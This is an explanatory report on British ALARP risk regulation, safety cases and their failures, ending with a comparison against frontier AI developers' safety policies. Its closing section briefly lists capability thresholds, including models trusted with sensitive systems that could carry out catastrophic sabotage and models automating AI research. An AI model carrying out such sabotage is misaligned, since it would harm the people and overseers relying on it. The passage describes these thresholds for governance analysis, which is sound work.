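If the engineers had started with training, they might have stopped there because it seemed to deal with most of the danger. Starting with the safest option means they have to justify each step down. They must also check whether a safeguard creates new dangers, such as the valve closing by accident and making a press drop its load. If the best solution will take years, the company may need to install a simpler one in the meantime.

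HSE adds that having controls available does not entitle a company to pursue any activity it likes. It gives the example of the RBMK reactor, the type that exploded at Chernobyl. Under certain conditions, when cooling water in this reactor turns to steam, the nuclear reaction speeds up and produces more heat and more steam. HSE said it would not license the design in Britain. It prefers reactors that stay as they are or move to a safer state when a fault occurs. Failing that, it prefers safeguards that are always working to those that must start when something goes wrong.

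### Removing a safeguard to save money

A company may later decide that an existing safeguard costs more than it is worth. Suppose a gas detection system costs £30,000 a year to maintain and prevents harm valued at £20,000 a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the company would switch it off. Safety engineers call this argument "reverse ALARP", and regulators reject it.

The main reason is that the legal duty continues after the company has installed the system. To stop maintaining it, the company would have to show that the cost of keeping it was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and here the cost is only one and a half times the benefit. HSE also starts from the present situation when it judges whether a risk is ALARP, so a company that has run the detectors for years would find it hard to argue that running them is not reasonably practicable. If the detectors are also good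 practice, ONR will not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to abandon them unless the alternative is at least as good.

A company can have legitimate reasons to remove a safeguard. It may have stopped using the gas, installed a better system, or found that false alarms cause dangerous shutdowns. The duty would in principle also allow removal if the cost of maintenance became grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But a series of small removals, each justified by a plausible calculation, could leave a plant much more dangerous than before.

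### The ratchet objection

Good practice is supposed to save effort, but Fingleton argues that in the nuclear industry it keeps raising expectations, even when nobody has found that the hazard is greater than previously thought. A company that wants approval for a reactor includes the latest safety features and presents extensive evidence for them. Inspectors then treat that design as good practice when they assess the next one.

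Companies contribute to this because they often treat guidance for inspectors as a list of requirements. Some call it "regulatory good practice", a mistake Fingleton finds revealing. He says companies without enough experienced staff rely on the guidance because they lack the expertise to defend another approach. They also overlook good practice from other dangerous industries, such as aviation, oil and gas, and pharmaceuticals, which introduce new products much faster.

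The clearest evidence of a ratchet comes from the regulators' own dose targets. When they revised the nuclear safety principles in 2006, they lowered these targets because companies had reduced the industry's average doses, although ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

Fingleton's main case study is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Some inspectors challenged its spent fuel pool by citing the 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B. The pool was on the reactor's operating deck, as is normal for boiling water reactors, and Hitachi-GE cited experience from abroad to support the design. The alternatives included a long ramp, two lifting systems and major changes to the building.

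According to Fingleton, the inspectors mistakenly applied a limit that belonged to a different kind of reactor. The case therefore shows how a rule can spread to a design where it does not belong, which is a somewhat different problem from standards rising over time.

The reactor's added air filters fit the ratchet argument better. The designers put them on the exhausts from the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Fingleton uses the case to illustrate companies' reluctance to argue, and does not say that an inspector demanded the filters. If inspectors treated the filters as good practice, the next company would have to install them or explain why not, even though nobody had shown they were worth the money.

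The consultancy TÜV UK (2022) argues that requiring good practice "must favour the past", because an innovative reactor cannot have as much supporting evidence as an existing one. Its designer needs operating experience to get a licence, but cannot gain that experience until the reactor is licensed.

However, the duty is meant to tighten as knowledge and technology improve, so rising standards are not a fault in themselves. Regulators could distinguish this tightening from a ratchet by asking what has changed since they accepted the previous design. If the only change is that another company has done more, the extra measure is possible but not necessarily reasonably practicable for everyone.

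### ONR's response

ONR began to address these complaints in 2026. The government published nine principles for applying ALARP, which it had developed with regulators and industry, according to ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). In these principles, the government encourages companies to use good practice and previous decisions so that they don't have to analyse every question from the beginning. It also warns that engineers who assess very unlikely events can add one cautious assumption to another. ONR set up a team to review its policies and began holding workshops for inspectors and companies on what good practice means.

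ONR also published a policy called *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. The announcement, which appeared alongside Wangmo's article, emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept and is not prescribed in law. It lists sources that inspectors may consider, from approved codes to wider industry and international practice. ONR presents the policy as a way to make regulation more efficient without lowering standards.

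This answers the claim that good practice is compulsory, but ONR's guide for inspectors had already made the same point in October 2025, a month before the taskforce reported. The guide stated that good practice had no legal basis and that companies could choose another approach. Companies had been treating good practice as compulsory anyway, so repeating the point may not change much by itself.

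According to the same guide, ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides. A company can therefore choose its method but generally has to provide as much protection, and the level required can rise as practice advances. Fingleton wanted companies, not regulators, to identify which practices apply, and regulators to challenge those choices in proportion to the risk. Companies would then have more control over the starting point, but they would also have an incentive to choose undemanding practices.

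Two of ONR's other policies may do more to stop the ratchet. When a company builds several reactors of the same design, ONR can let it use the previous one as a template, generally without reopening arguments that the company has already settled. The overall risk must be low and the timescale reasonable, and the company must still learn from experience. ONR also intends to use the judgements of overseas regulators wherever possible, and expects the greatest benefit when several countries have reviewed the same new reactor. A policy like this might have shortened the dispute over the fuel pool.

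The 2026 revision of ONR's safety principles is meant partly to reflect the latest technology and industry practice, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026), a notice from the NIA, the industry's trade association. Keeping the principles up to date is sensible, but it also ratchets up requirements unless inspectors check that each new expectation is worth its cost.

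### When nobody knows the probability

Good practice is least helpful when a hazard is new or poorly understood, or when people encounter it in an unusual way. The company then has to assess the risk from first principles, but may have no reliable figures to work with. To deal with this, HSE's 2001 document first distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance.

Ignorance means that people are unaware of something that affects the risk. No calculation can correct for a danger that nobody has thought of, so HSE recommends consulting experts from many fields and publishing its thinking early enough for others to point out what it has missed.

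Uncertainty means that people know which factors matter but cannot say precisely how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. HSE describes three forms:

- Data may be sparse or contain random errors. Analysts can express this with confidence limits and test how much it affects the result.
- The model may be wrong. For example, engineers may disagree about how quickly a crack will grow in the wall of a pressure vessel. Peer review and rival models help, but if nobody can test the rival models, the decision depends on expert judgement.
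- The system may be unpredictable because tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. Better measurements then help only up to a point.

HSE's procedures depend on what is uncertain. It presents them on a map with two axes, one for knowledge of the likelihood and one for knowledge of the consequences. The corners of the map are:

| | Consequences fairly well known | Consequences very uncertain |
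|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood fairly well known** | Carry out a conventional risk assessment | Assign presumed consequences and work through scenarios |
| **Likelihood very uncertain** | Assume the event will happen and concentrate on its consequences | Approaching ignorance |

Analysts can test their assumptions in a conventional risk assessment, but as uncertainty about a hazard grows, they rely more on cautious assumptions that they cannot test. HSE also suggests drawing on past experience of the same general type of hazard.

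HSE gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example of a hazard whose possible severity matters more than its probability. Regulators may be unable to estimate how often a released organism would spread, but they can ask what would happen if it did and require controls that match those consequences. HSE offers no comparable method for hazards whose likelihood and consequences are both very uncertain, apart from its general advice on ignorance.

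More research can move a hazard towards the corner where conventional assessment works, but it does not necessarily make the hazard safer. Frequent inspections may help engineers predict more accurately when a component will fail, but the component is just as likely to fail unless somebody repairs it.

### Precaution and credible scenarios

The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive action. HSE invokes it when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, but the evidence is too uncertain for HSE to evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue a normal assessment.

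A "good reason" can be a close similarity to something known to be dangerous, or a sound theory of how the harm would occur, which other experts have tested if necessary. This rules out pure speculation without requiring an accident to have happened first.

HSE then constructs credible scenarios of how the hazard could cause harm. They range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on how uncertain the evidence is. HSE uses these scenarios to make assumptions about likelihood and consequences where evidence is lacking. If a chemical is suspected of causing cancer, for instance, HSE may assume that it does and require very strict controls.

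HSE's exposure limits for dangerous substances in 2001 show how a regulator can turn such assumptions into an enforceable rule. For substances that could cause cancer or asthma, scientists often could not identify a safe level of exposure or calculate the probability of harm. HSE's system instead set a maximum at the level that was reasonably practicable in the type of work where exposure was hardest to control. Employers still had the usual duty to reduce exposure further. The limit was based on what employers could achieve, so setting it did not require an estimate of the yearly risk of death.

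If even the best available controls leave people in serious danger, a limit based on what is achievable will allow that danger to continue. In such cases HSE would consider a ban like the one on 2-naphthylamine.

The choice of scenarios is open to dispute. A company that chooses mild ones can justify weak controls, while a critic who insists on the worst imaginable case can make almost any activity look intolerable. HSE says the scenarios should reflect what could happen in reality. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of safety, but it accepts that repeated, thorough searches that find no harm may indicate a low risk. It also warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to delay a decision.

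### Applying ALARP to complex models

Engineers already face some of these problems when they consider letting software make safety decisions. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to apply the test to complex models, including machine learning systems, in safety-critical engineering. Three of its five authors list HSE as an affiliation.

They define model risk as the expected harm from a model's wrong or misused outputs, after allowing for its benefits. A model creates this risk only when somebody acts on what it produces. For a given true situation *s*, the expected cost of using model *m* is:

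R(m, s) = Σ C(o, s) × P(o | s)

Here *o* is a possible output of the model, P(o | s) is the probability of that output in situation *s*, and C(o, s) is the cost of the decision it leads to. The analyst multiplies the probability by the cost for each possible output, adds up the products, and compares the total with the cost of existing practice, which also has risks.

Their example is weld inspection. A missed flaw in a pipeline or pressure vessel can lead to a leak or a rupture, so inspectors examine X-ray images (radiographs) of the welds. Di Francesco and colleagues trained an image-recognition model to sort radiographs into four groups: no flaw, cracking, porosity (small holes) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not fill the joint. The model classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. It passed two of the 64 cracked welds and seven of the 45 porous ones as sound.

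The study then compared three approaches. In the manual one, a person checks every image at a cost of £350 and never makes a mistake. In the automated one, the company acts on the model's answer without checking it. In the hybrid one, a person checks only the images in which the model detects cracking or lack of penetration. The expected costs of inspection, repair and failure for each radiograph were:

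| True condition of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid approach was cheapest for sound welds, and manual inspection was cheapest for welds with any of the three kinds of flaw. The best choice for a whole project therefore depends on what share of its welds are flawed. If the three kinds are equally common, the hybrid approach costs least overall only when more than about 84.5 per cent of the welds are sound.

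In the last row of the table, the model correctly identified all 60 test images with lack of penetration, but this does not prove that it will never miss such a flaw. The researchers' statistical method, which starts by treating all four answers as equally likely, leaves a chance of about 1 in 64 that the model will call the weld sound. On their assumptions, the resulting failure costs about £97,500 on average, so this chance adds roughly £1,500 to the expected cost of each flawed weld, more than four times the cost of having a person look at it.

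More testing could reduce this uncertainty, but it costs money. Di Francesco and colleagues calculated how much a company should pay for it from how likely the results were to change the company's decision. For 100 radiographs showing lack of penetration, even perfect information about the model's reliability would be worth no more than £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because the hybrid approach would remain the best choice whatever the tests found. They concluded that model risk is ALARP once further verification would cost more than it is worth.

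This conclusion is more lenient than British law, because it lets a company stop testing as soon as the costs exceed the benefits, whereas the law lets it stop only when the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. With a disproportion factor of 2, the company might have to spend up to about £10,000 on testing, and with a factor of 10, about £51,000. The study also treats all harm as a financial cost, so a company would have to include a monetary value for any deaths in its estimate of the cost of a failure.

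By contrast, the assumption that human inspectors are perfect puts the model at a disadvantage. The researchers admit that this assumption is unrealistic, and chose it to make the comparison as hard as possible for the model. Real inspectors get tired and make mistakes, so the model might do better against them than it does in the table.

Di Francesco and colleagues also recommend borrowing good practice from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, which official reviewers blamed partly on misplaced trust in sophisticated models, regulators in Britain and the United States introduced rules on model risk. British banks must keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff challenge them and hold the board accountable for them. A company can adopt such controls even if it cannot calculate the risk. The controls need to continue after a model enters service, because its performance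 may decline when conditions change.

The calculation is harder to apply to other uses. It works for welds because the company knows which decision the model will inform, can list the possible flaws, has test images with known answers and can roughly estimate the cost of failure. In HSE's terms, conventional risk assessment suits this case. A company could not do the same calculation for a general-purpose model whose users will choose their own tasks, some of which nobody has foreseen. It would have to rely on credible scenarios and controls suited to the worst of them.

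## Who must prove what: safety cases, inspectors and courts

A company usually knows far more about its own hazards than anyone who might question its decisions, so British law makes the company justify those decisions. After an accident it may have to do so in front of a jury, and in the most dangerous industries it has to satisfy a regulator before it can start.

### Section 40

In most criminal trials, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, however, anyone charged with failing to do what was reasonably practicable has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

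The prosecution must first prove that the accused owed a duty and exposed people to a risk. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that prosecutors need only show a risk of injury arising from the state of affairs at work, without identifying particular things the employer did wrong. The employer must then prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the defence is more likely than not to be true. If jurors think there is a 40 per cent chance that the employer did everything reasonable, under section 40 they should convict, although a doubt that large would normally lead to an acquittal.

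Within months of the Act, an MP objected to placing the burden of proof on defendants. Hansard (1975) records that the minister, Harold Walker, refused to move it to the prosecution because defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty.

In *R v Davies*, where a reversing digger had crushed a subcontractor to death, the courts gave fuller reasons for making defendants prove their defence. The Court of Appeal summarised the reasoning in *R v AH Ltd* (2021). People who choose to run a regulated business accept the controls that come with it, and they should know what they did and why. If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, the trial would focus on what the regulator thought the company should have done. In the most complicated cases, only the company might have the relevant expertise.

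The judges in *Davies* also relied on the fact that the accused did not face prison. Parliament changed that in 2008, and courts can now imprison an individual for up to two years, impose a fine, or do both. They can only fine a company, but the fine has no upper limit. A director is also guilty if the prosecution proves that the company's offence involved the director's consent, connivance or neglect.

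In *AH Ltd*, a nursing home company and one of its directors asked the court to reconsider the rule. A resident had died after scalding water entered her bath. The defendants' lawyers argued that reasonable practicability was part of the offence, so the prosecution should prove it. They added that HSE had ample powers to investigate, that both sides called expert witnesses anyway, and that a director could go to prison even if the jury was not sure of their guilt.

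The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, mainly because the House of Lords had approved *Davies* in *Chargot*, when prison sentences were already available. That precedent meant the judges did not have to answer each objection. The objection about prison has some force, because although a large company can reasonably bear the burden of explaining its own plant, it is harder to justify imprisoning somebody whom a jury thinks may well be innocent.

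### Permission before, prosecution after

Most employers never have to ask a regulator for permission. They assess their own risks and choose their own controls. Inspectors from HSE or the local council may visit. Prosecutors usually bring cases after an injury, even though the law requires them to show only a risk.

Inspectors can also act without waiting for a court. If they believe an activity carries a risk of serious injury, they can serve a prohibition notice that stops it at once. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the notice normally stays in force in the meantime. In 2013 inspectors served one on Chevron because the stairways to a North Sea helideck looked dangerously corroded. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that a tribunal could consider those results, although the inspectors could not have known them when they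 acted.

Stopping work after a danger appears is a poor safeguard if the first sign of trouble may be an explosion. The law therefore requires some operators to make their case in advance:

- A nuclear operator needs a site licence. Its conditions require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and ONR can hold a project at stages such as construction and first operation.
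- An offshore oil or gas operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case before it can run an installation.
- The operator of a large chemical site must submit a safety report. Regulators do not license the site, but they must prohibit operation if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

The operator still owes the duty after the regulator accepts its safety case, and a court can still decide that the operator did too little. Section 40 also applies to prosecutions under the offshore and chemical regulations.

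### Piper Alpha

The offshore regime came out of the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform run by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988 the night shift started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines connecting the platform to neighbouring ones, and 167 people died.

Inspection and prosecution had both failed to prevent this. Government inspectors had visited the platform in June. Earlier that year Occidental had pleaded guilty over a worker's death there in 1987, which followed a poor handover between shifts.

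Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the inspections had been too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case for each installation, and that HSE take over safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production. Regulations in 1992 put the safety case into law.

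Cullen wanted operators to look for dangers themselves, because no inspector could find them all in a short visit. He later led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where he again argued that writing a safety case should make people search for ways to lower the risk.

### What an assessor looks for

ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, describes a safety case as a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. Suppose an operator claims that a gas leak in the pump room will not reach the control room. It argues that detectors will close the valves within ten seconds and that a fire wall separates the rooms. The evidence would include test results for the wall and maintenance records for the detectors.

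The ALARP part of a safety case lists what else the operator could do and explains why it has not done it. HSE told its chemical-site inspectors that operators would rarely run out of options short of shutting the plant down, which made an empty list a warning sign. HSE commissioned a database of possible safety measures, and another of their costs, so that inspectors could suggest options an operator had missed.

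Assessors check only samples, and give more attention to the parts where a mistake would matter most. In the pump room example, the operator might claim that the detectors fail once in 1,000 leaks. If the maintenance records show four failures in 400 tests, the true figure is nearer one in 100. An undetected leak is then ten times as likely as claimed, and the operator's reasons for refusing a second set of detectors may no longer hold.

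ONR also lists common symptoms of a weak case:

- The document describes the plant as its designers drew it, and ignores later changes and wear.
- The company wrote the ALARP argument after it had made the decision, and "bolted on" the reasoning at the end.
- Low calculated probabilities take the place of sound engineering.
- The company relies on expert judgement that nobody has challenged.

ONR also expects the operator to identify areas of significant optimism or uncertainty in its safety case and explain how it will deal with them. If a company has used artificial intelligence to draft the case or analyse safety, it should say where and how.

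The operator has to keep the safety case up to date and normally reviews it in full at least every ten years. If a review reveals a major shortfall, ONR expects immediate action, even if the review is unfinished. If ONR judges that an old facility's risks have become intolerable, it expects the operator to stop, unless there is no safer alternative.

### Nimrod XV230

A safety case can also give false reassurance. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review of the loss. He recalled in *Zen and safety cases* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

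BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, and had set out to document its safety rather than seriously test it. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers (extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*).

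The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were some evidence that it was safe. But engineers had modified the aircraft and its parts had aged, so the early flights revealed little about its condition in 2006. A long record is also weak evidence about rare accidents.

The people who knew the aircraft best had little part in the process. Operators at its base, RAF Kinloss, did not know the original safety case existed, and the full version was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases that argue a machine is safe without examining what might make it unsafe, and called them self-fulfilling prophecies.

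In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the Ministry of Defence's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. They included a new independent authority for military airworthiness and a different approach to safety cases.

### Too long to use

Haddon-Cave complained that companies often padded safety cases to justify their invoices and give the report a "thud factor". Sixteen years later, Fingleton's taskforce made a similar complaint about the nuclear industry and called for simpler cases without duplication.

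The problem extends beyond nuclear power. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* reports on a meeting of about 30 senior practitioners in June 2026. They said that offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and that very few of the workers the cases protect will ever read one. Operators are also reluctant to revise a long case, because doing so can reopen questions that a regulator has settled. Some participants said that ALARP had come to mean "as low as the regulator will permit".

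The same month, ONR replaced two of its guides for inspectors with the single guide on safety cases. ONR said in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* that it wanted to help operators return their cases to their original purpose as practical documents that people use to run a plant safely. The guide tells inspectors not to insist on a particular format or notation, and reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of failings in an appendix.

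This is a sensible response to the complaint about length, but shortening alone would not have made the Nimrod safety case sound. Someone independent needed to look for the fuel leak. A shorter document makes that easier only if the operator keeps the evidence behind it and the regulator has people who can challenge it.

The practitioners described promising alternatives. The Low Level Waste Repository, a nuclear disposal site in Cumbria, has digital safety cases in which a change to one system carries across to the others. Sellafield, also in Cumbria, presents its evidence at three levels of detail for different readers. The practitioners also suggested that one line of justification should be enough when a risk falls below a threshold that makes it "intrinsically ALARP". The law contains no such threshold, but one line may well be enough to explain why nothing more is reasonable.

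### Does the system work?

British workplaces have become much safer. According to HSE (2026), work accidents killed 126 workers in Great Britain in 2025/26, down from 495 in 1981. The latest rate is 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers, or about 1 in 270,000.

HSE's *Comparisons of work-related fatal injuries between Great Britain and other countries* (2026) compares Britain with each of 35 countries, adjusting for the size of the workforce and the mix of industries. Only the Netherlands had a clearly lower rate. A figure of 2 in this selection means twice the British rate:

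| Country | Estimated rate of fatal injury relative to Great Britain |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.6 |
| Sweden | 1.1 (not a statistically significant difference) |
| Australia | 1.8 |
| Ireland | 2.0 |
| France | 2.7 |
| New Zealand | 3.2 |
| United States | 4.4 |

HSE warns that countries define and report deaths differently, so the figures are only indicative. Even so, they suggest that the British system does not perform badly.

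The figures do not show that the ALARP duty is the reason for Britain's lower death rate. Australia, New Zealand and Ireland have similar duties, including the idea of gross disproportion, but their estimated death rates are between 1.8 and 3.2 times Britain's. Enforcement, working habits and reporting may all contribute to the difference. Deaths were also falling at broadly similar rates in most of the countries, whatever their laws.

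The British figures raise the same difficulty. In 2011 the government asked Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management, to review safety law. His report, *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011), noted that fatal injuries had fallen from 651 in 1974, the year of the Act, to 171 in 2010/11. But Britain had also lost many dangerous jobs. HSE research attributed 24 per cent of the latest decade's fall in the fatal injury rate to the shift from manufacturing and heavy industry to services. The other 76 per cent had other causes, which could include regulation, better machinery or better medical care.

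Löfstedt found little peer-reviewed research on the direct effect of the law, but better evidence on businesses' motives. In one survey, almost 70 per cent of businesses named legal obligations among their three main reasons for managing health and safety. Another review found some evidence linking regulations in construction and offshore work to less harm. Löfstedt saw no case for radical change and thought that most problems came from people misapplying the rules. For example, the holiday company Butlins banned bumping on its dodgems for supposed safety reasons.

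HSE's *Evaluation of reducing risks, protecting people* examined who the agency's 2001 account of the tolerability framework had reached and whether that account made HSE's decisions more transparent. The study used a telephone survey, interviews and focus groups, and was not designed to measure whether the framework had prevented any deaths.

These accident figures omit diseases that develop slowly. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people in Britain in 2024, about 17 times the latest yearly toll from workplace accidents. Many of those who died inhaled asbestos fibres before the 1980s, so the deaths reflect how well an earlier generation controlled the risk.

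The figures are even less informative about disasters, because most fatal accidents at work are events such as falls from a height. If fifty chemical sites were each exactly at HSE's limit of a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident with 50 or more deaths, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of a decade without such an accident. If every site were ten times more dangerous, the chance would still be about 37 per cent. Regulators therefore cannot judge from accident counts whether safety cases are preventing catastrophes, and have to examine the controls directly.

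### What the duty depends on

Piper Alpha and Nimrod both happened while somebody had a legal duty to keep people safe, but in each case the institutions that should have enforced it were weak.

A regulator needs enough competent staff to recognise a bad argument. Cullen's inquiry found that the offshore inspectorate had too few inspectors. The practitioners at the Hazards Forum worried that experienced people are leaving the nuclear and rail industries, and that an inspector who has never worked in an industry will struggle to judge what is proportionate there. The regulator must also be independent. The Ministry of Defence operated the Nimrod, was responsible for certifying it as safe, and hired the companies that wrote and checked the safety case.

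Competent inspectors still need information. The 1974 Act lets them enter premises and investigate, and the company must set out its reasoning in advance in a safety case. Section 40 is another reason for the company to keep good records, since it may have to prove that it did enough. None of this helps much if the company has never looked for the danger, as happened with the Nimrod.

An operator has a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly and well if it cannot start work until it does. Once it is operating, it may benefit from delay unless inspectors can shut it down.

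Finally, the duty-holder must face a penalty for failing to control the risk. Löfstedt cites a study which found that employers bore only 3 per cent of the cost of occupational asthma, while the sick workers and the state bore the rest. Without penalties, an employer would have little financial reason to prevent the disease. Prosecutors cannot charge the Crown under the 1974 Act, so the Ministry of Defence faced no threat of a fine over the Nimrod.

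Penalties also deter less when an accident could do more damage than the company is worth. A firm with £1 billion in assets loses no more by causing £100 billion of harm than by causing £1 billion, because it is bankrupt either way. For hazards on that scale, a regulator's power to refuse permission beforehand matters more than the prospect of a trial.

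## What frontier AI developers are bound to today

A frontier AI developer can release a model in Britain, the European Union or the United States without a licence, whereas a nuclear operator has to satisfy ONR before it starts a reactor. President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that created a review of frontier models before release, but PPC Land reported that the review is voluntary. The main restraints on developers are their own promises and policies, and a few recent laws that often require them to write and follow such policies.

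### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. According to the UK government, each framework would define when severe risks are "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigates them. If a company could not keep risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

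The language of the Seoul commitments resembles that of HSE's top band. But each signatory sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", whereas HSE set the same thresholds for every employer. The signatories also did not promise to keep reducing a risk once it was below the threshold. The UK government announced that 27 countries at the same summit had agreed to develop shared thresholds, but they have not agreed on a numerical limit.

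METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first element they share is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without new safeguards. The threshold determines when stricter controls begin, much as Britain's rules on major chemical hazards apply to a site once it holds at least 10 tonnes of chlorine. Unlike HSE's limits, it does not set how likely an accident may be once those controls are in place.

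### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic used to have a rule much like HSE's upper limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time.

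Anthropic removed this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Each of its rivals could use the same argument, and if all of them did, none would have to stop.

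The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It lists four capability thresholds:

- models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- models that people trust with sensitive systems and that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences
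- models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including AI research itself

At the first threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends that any developer "make a strong argument" that neither its users nor anyone who steals the model will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Its own decisions depend on a Risk Report that it publishes every three to six months, in which it explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated officer approve the report. If their case relies heavily on the risks that rivals already impose, the board and a separate trust must approve it too.

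These limits are capabilities and qualitative judgements, and none is a probability of harm. The capabilities are also hard to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling out the possibility required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July.

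Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a model that can automate AI research and a significant lead over competitors. That delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it is ahead. The second is when all competitors with models that capable have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse.

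Another promise comes closer to ALARP. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort to meet or exceed" that standard. This is a little like relevant good practice, but HSE treats good practice as a minimum, while Anthropic says it will not necessarily delay a model to catch up. The promise also does not cover precautions that no competitor has tried.

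Anthropic can be more cautious than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it had also delayed training. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose that day despite the slowdown.

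Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's recent steps voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. Anthropic's policy page, updated two days after the pause, still listed the July version as current, so the pause added no new commitment to the policy.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

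OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets the laws of California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts abilities into tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

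OpenAI uses its capability tiers to help judge the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". Its limit is therefore a qualitative level of risk. Once the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, OpenAI may deploy the model, and it states no duty to reduce the risk further. It does record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, both useful parts of any safety case.

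OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths. HSE's criterion for societal risk uses almost the same death toll, but also sets a maximum frequency for such incidents. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of several kinds of harm, but it hasn't published what probability it would consider too high.

Fortune (2025) reported that under its revised *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. The company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

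Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on "Critical Capability Levels", with lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some risks. If a model reaches neither, the company automatically treats its risk as acceptable. Under the UK framework, this would mean that the duty to reduce risk ends at the broadly acceptable line, but HSE and ONR say it continues below that line. When a model reaches a level for a capability that people could misuse, the company may release it after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Among other things, it considers whether other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected, because releasing its own model would then add little danger.

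Google DeepMind also wants safeguards to be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Unlike the gross disproportion test, its framework does not give safety extra weight in this balance. A critical review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the lower capability levels but found that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

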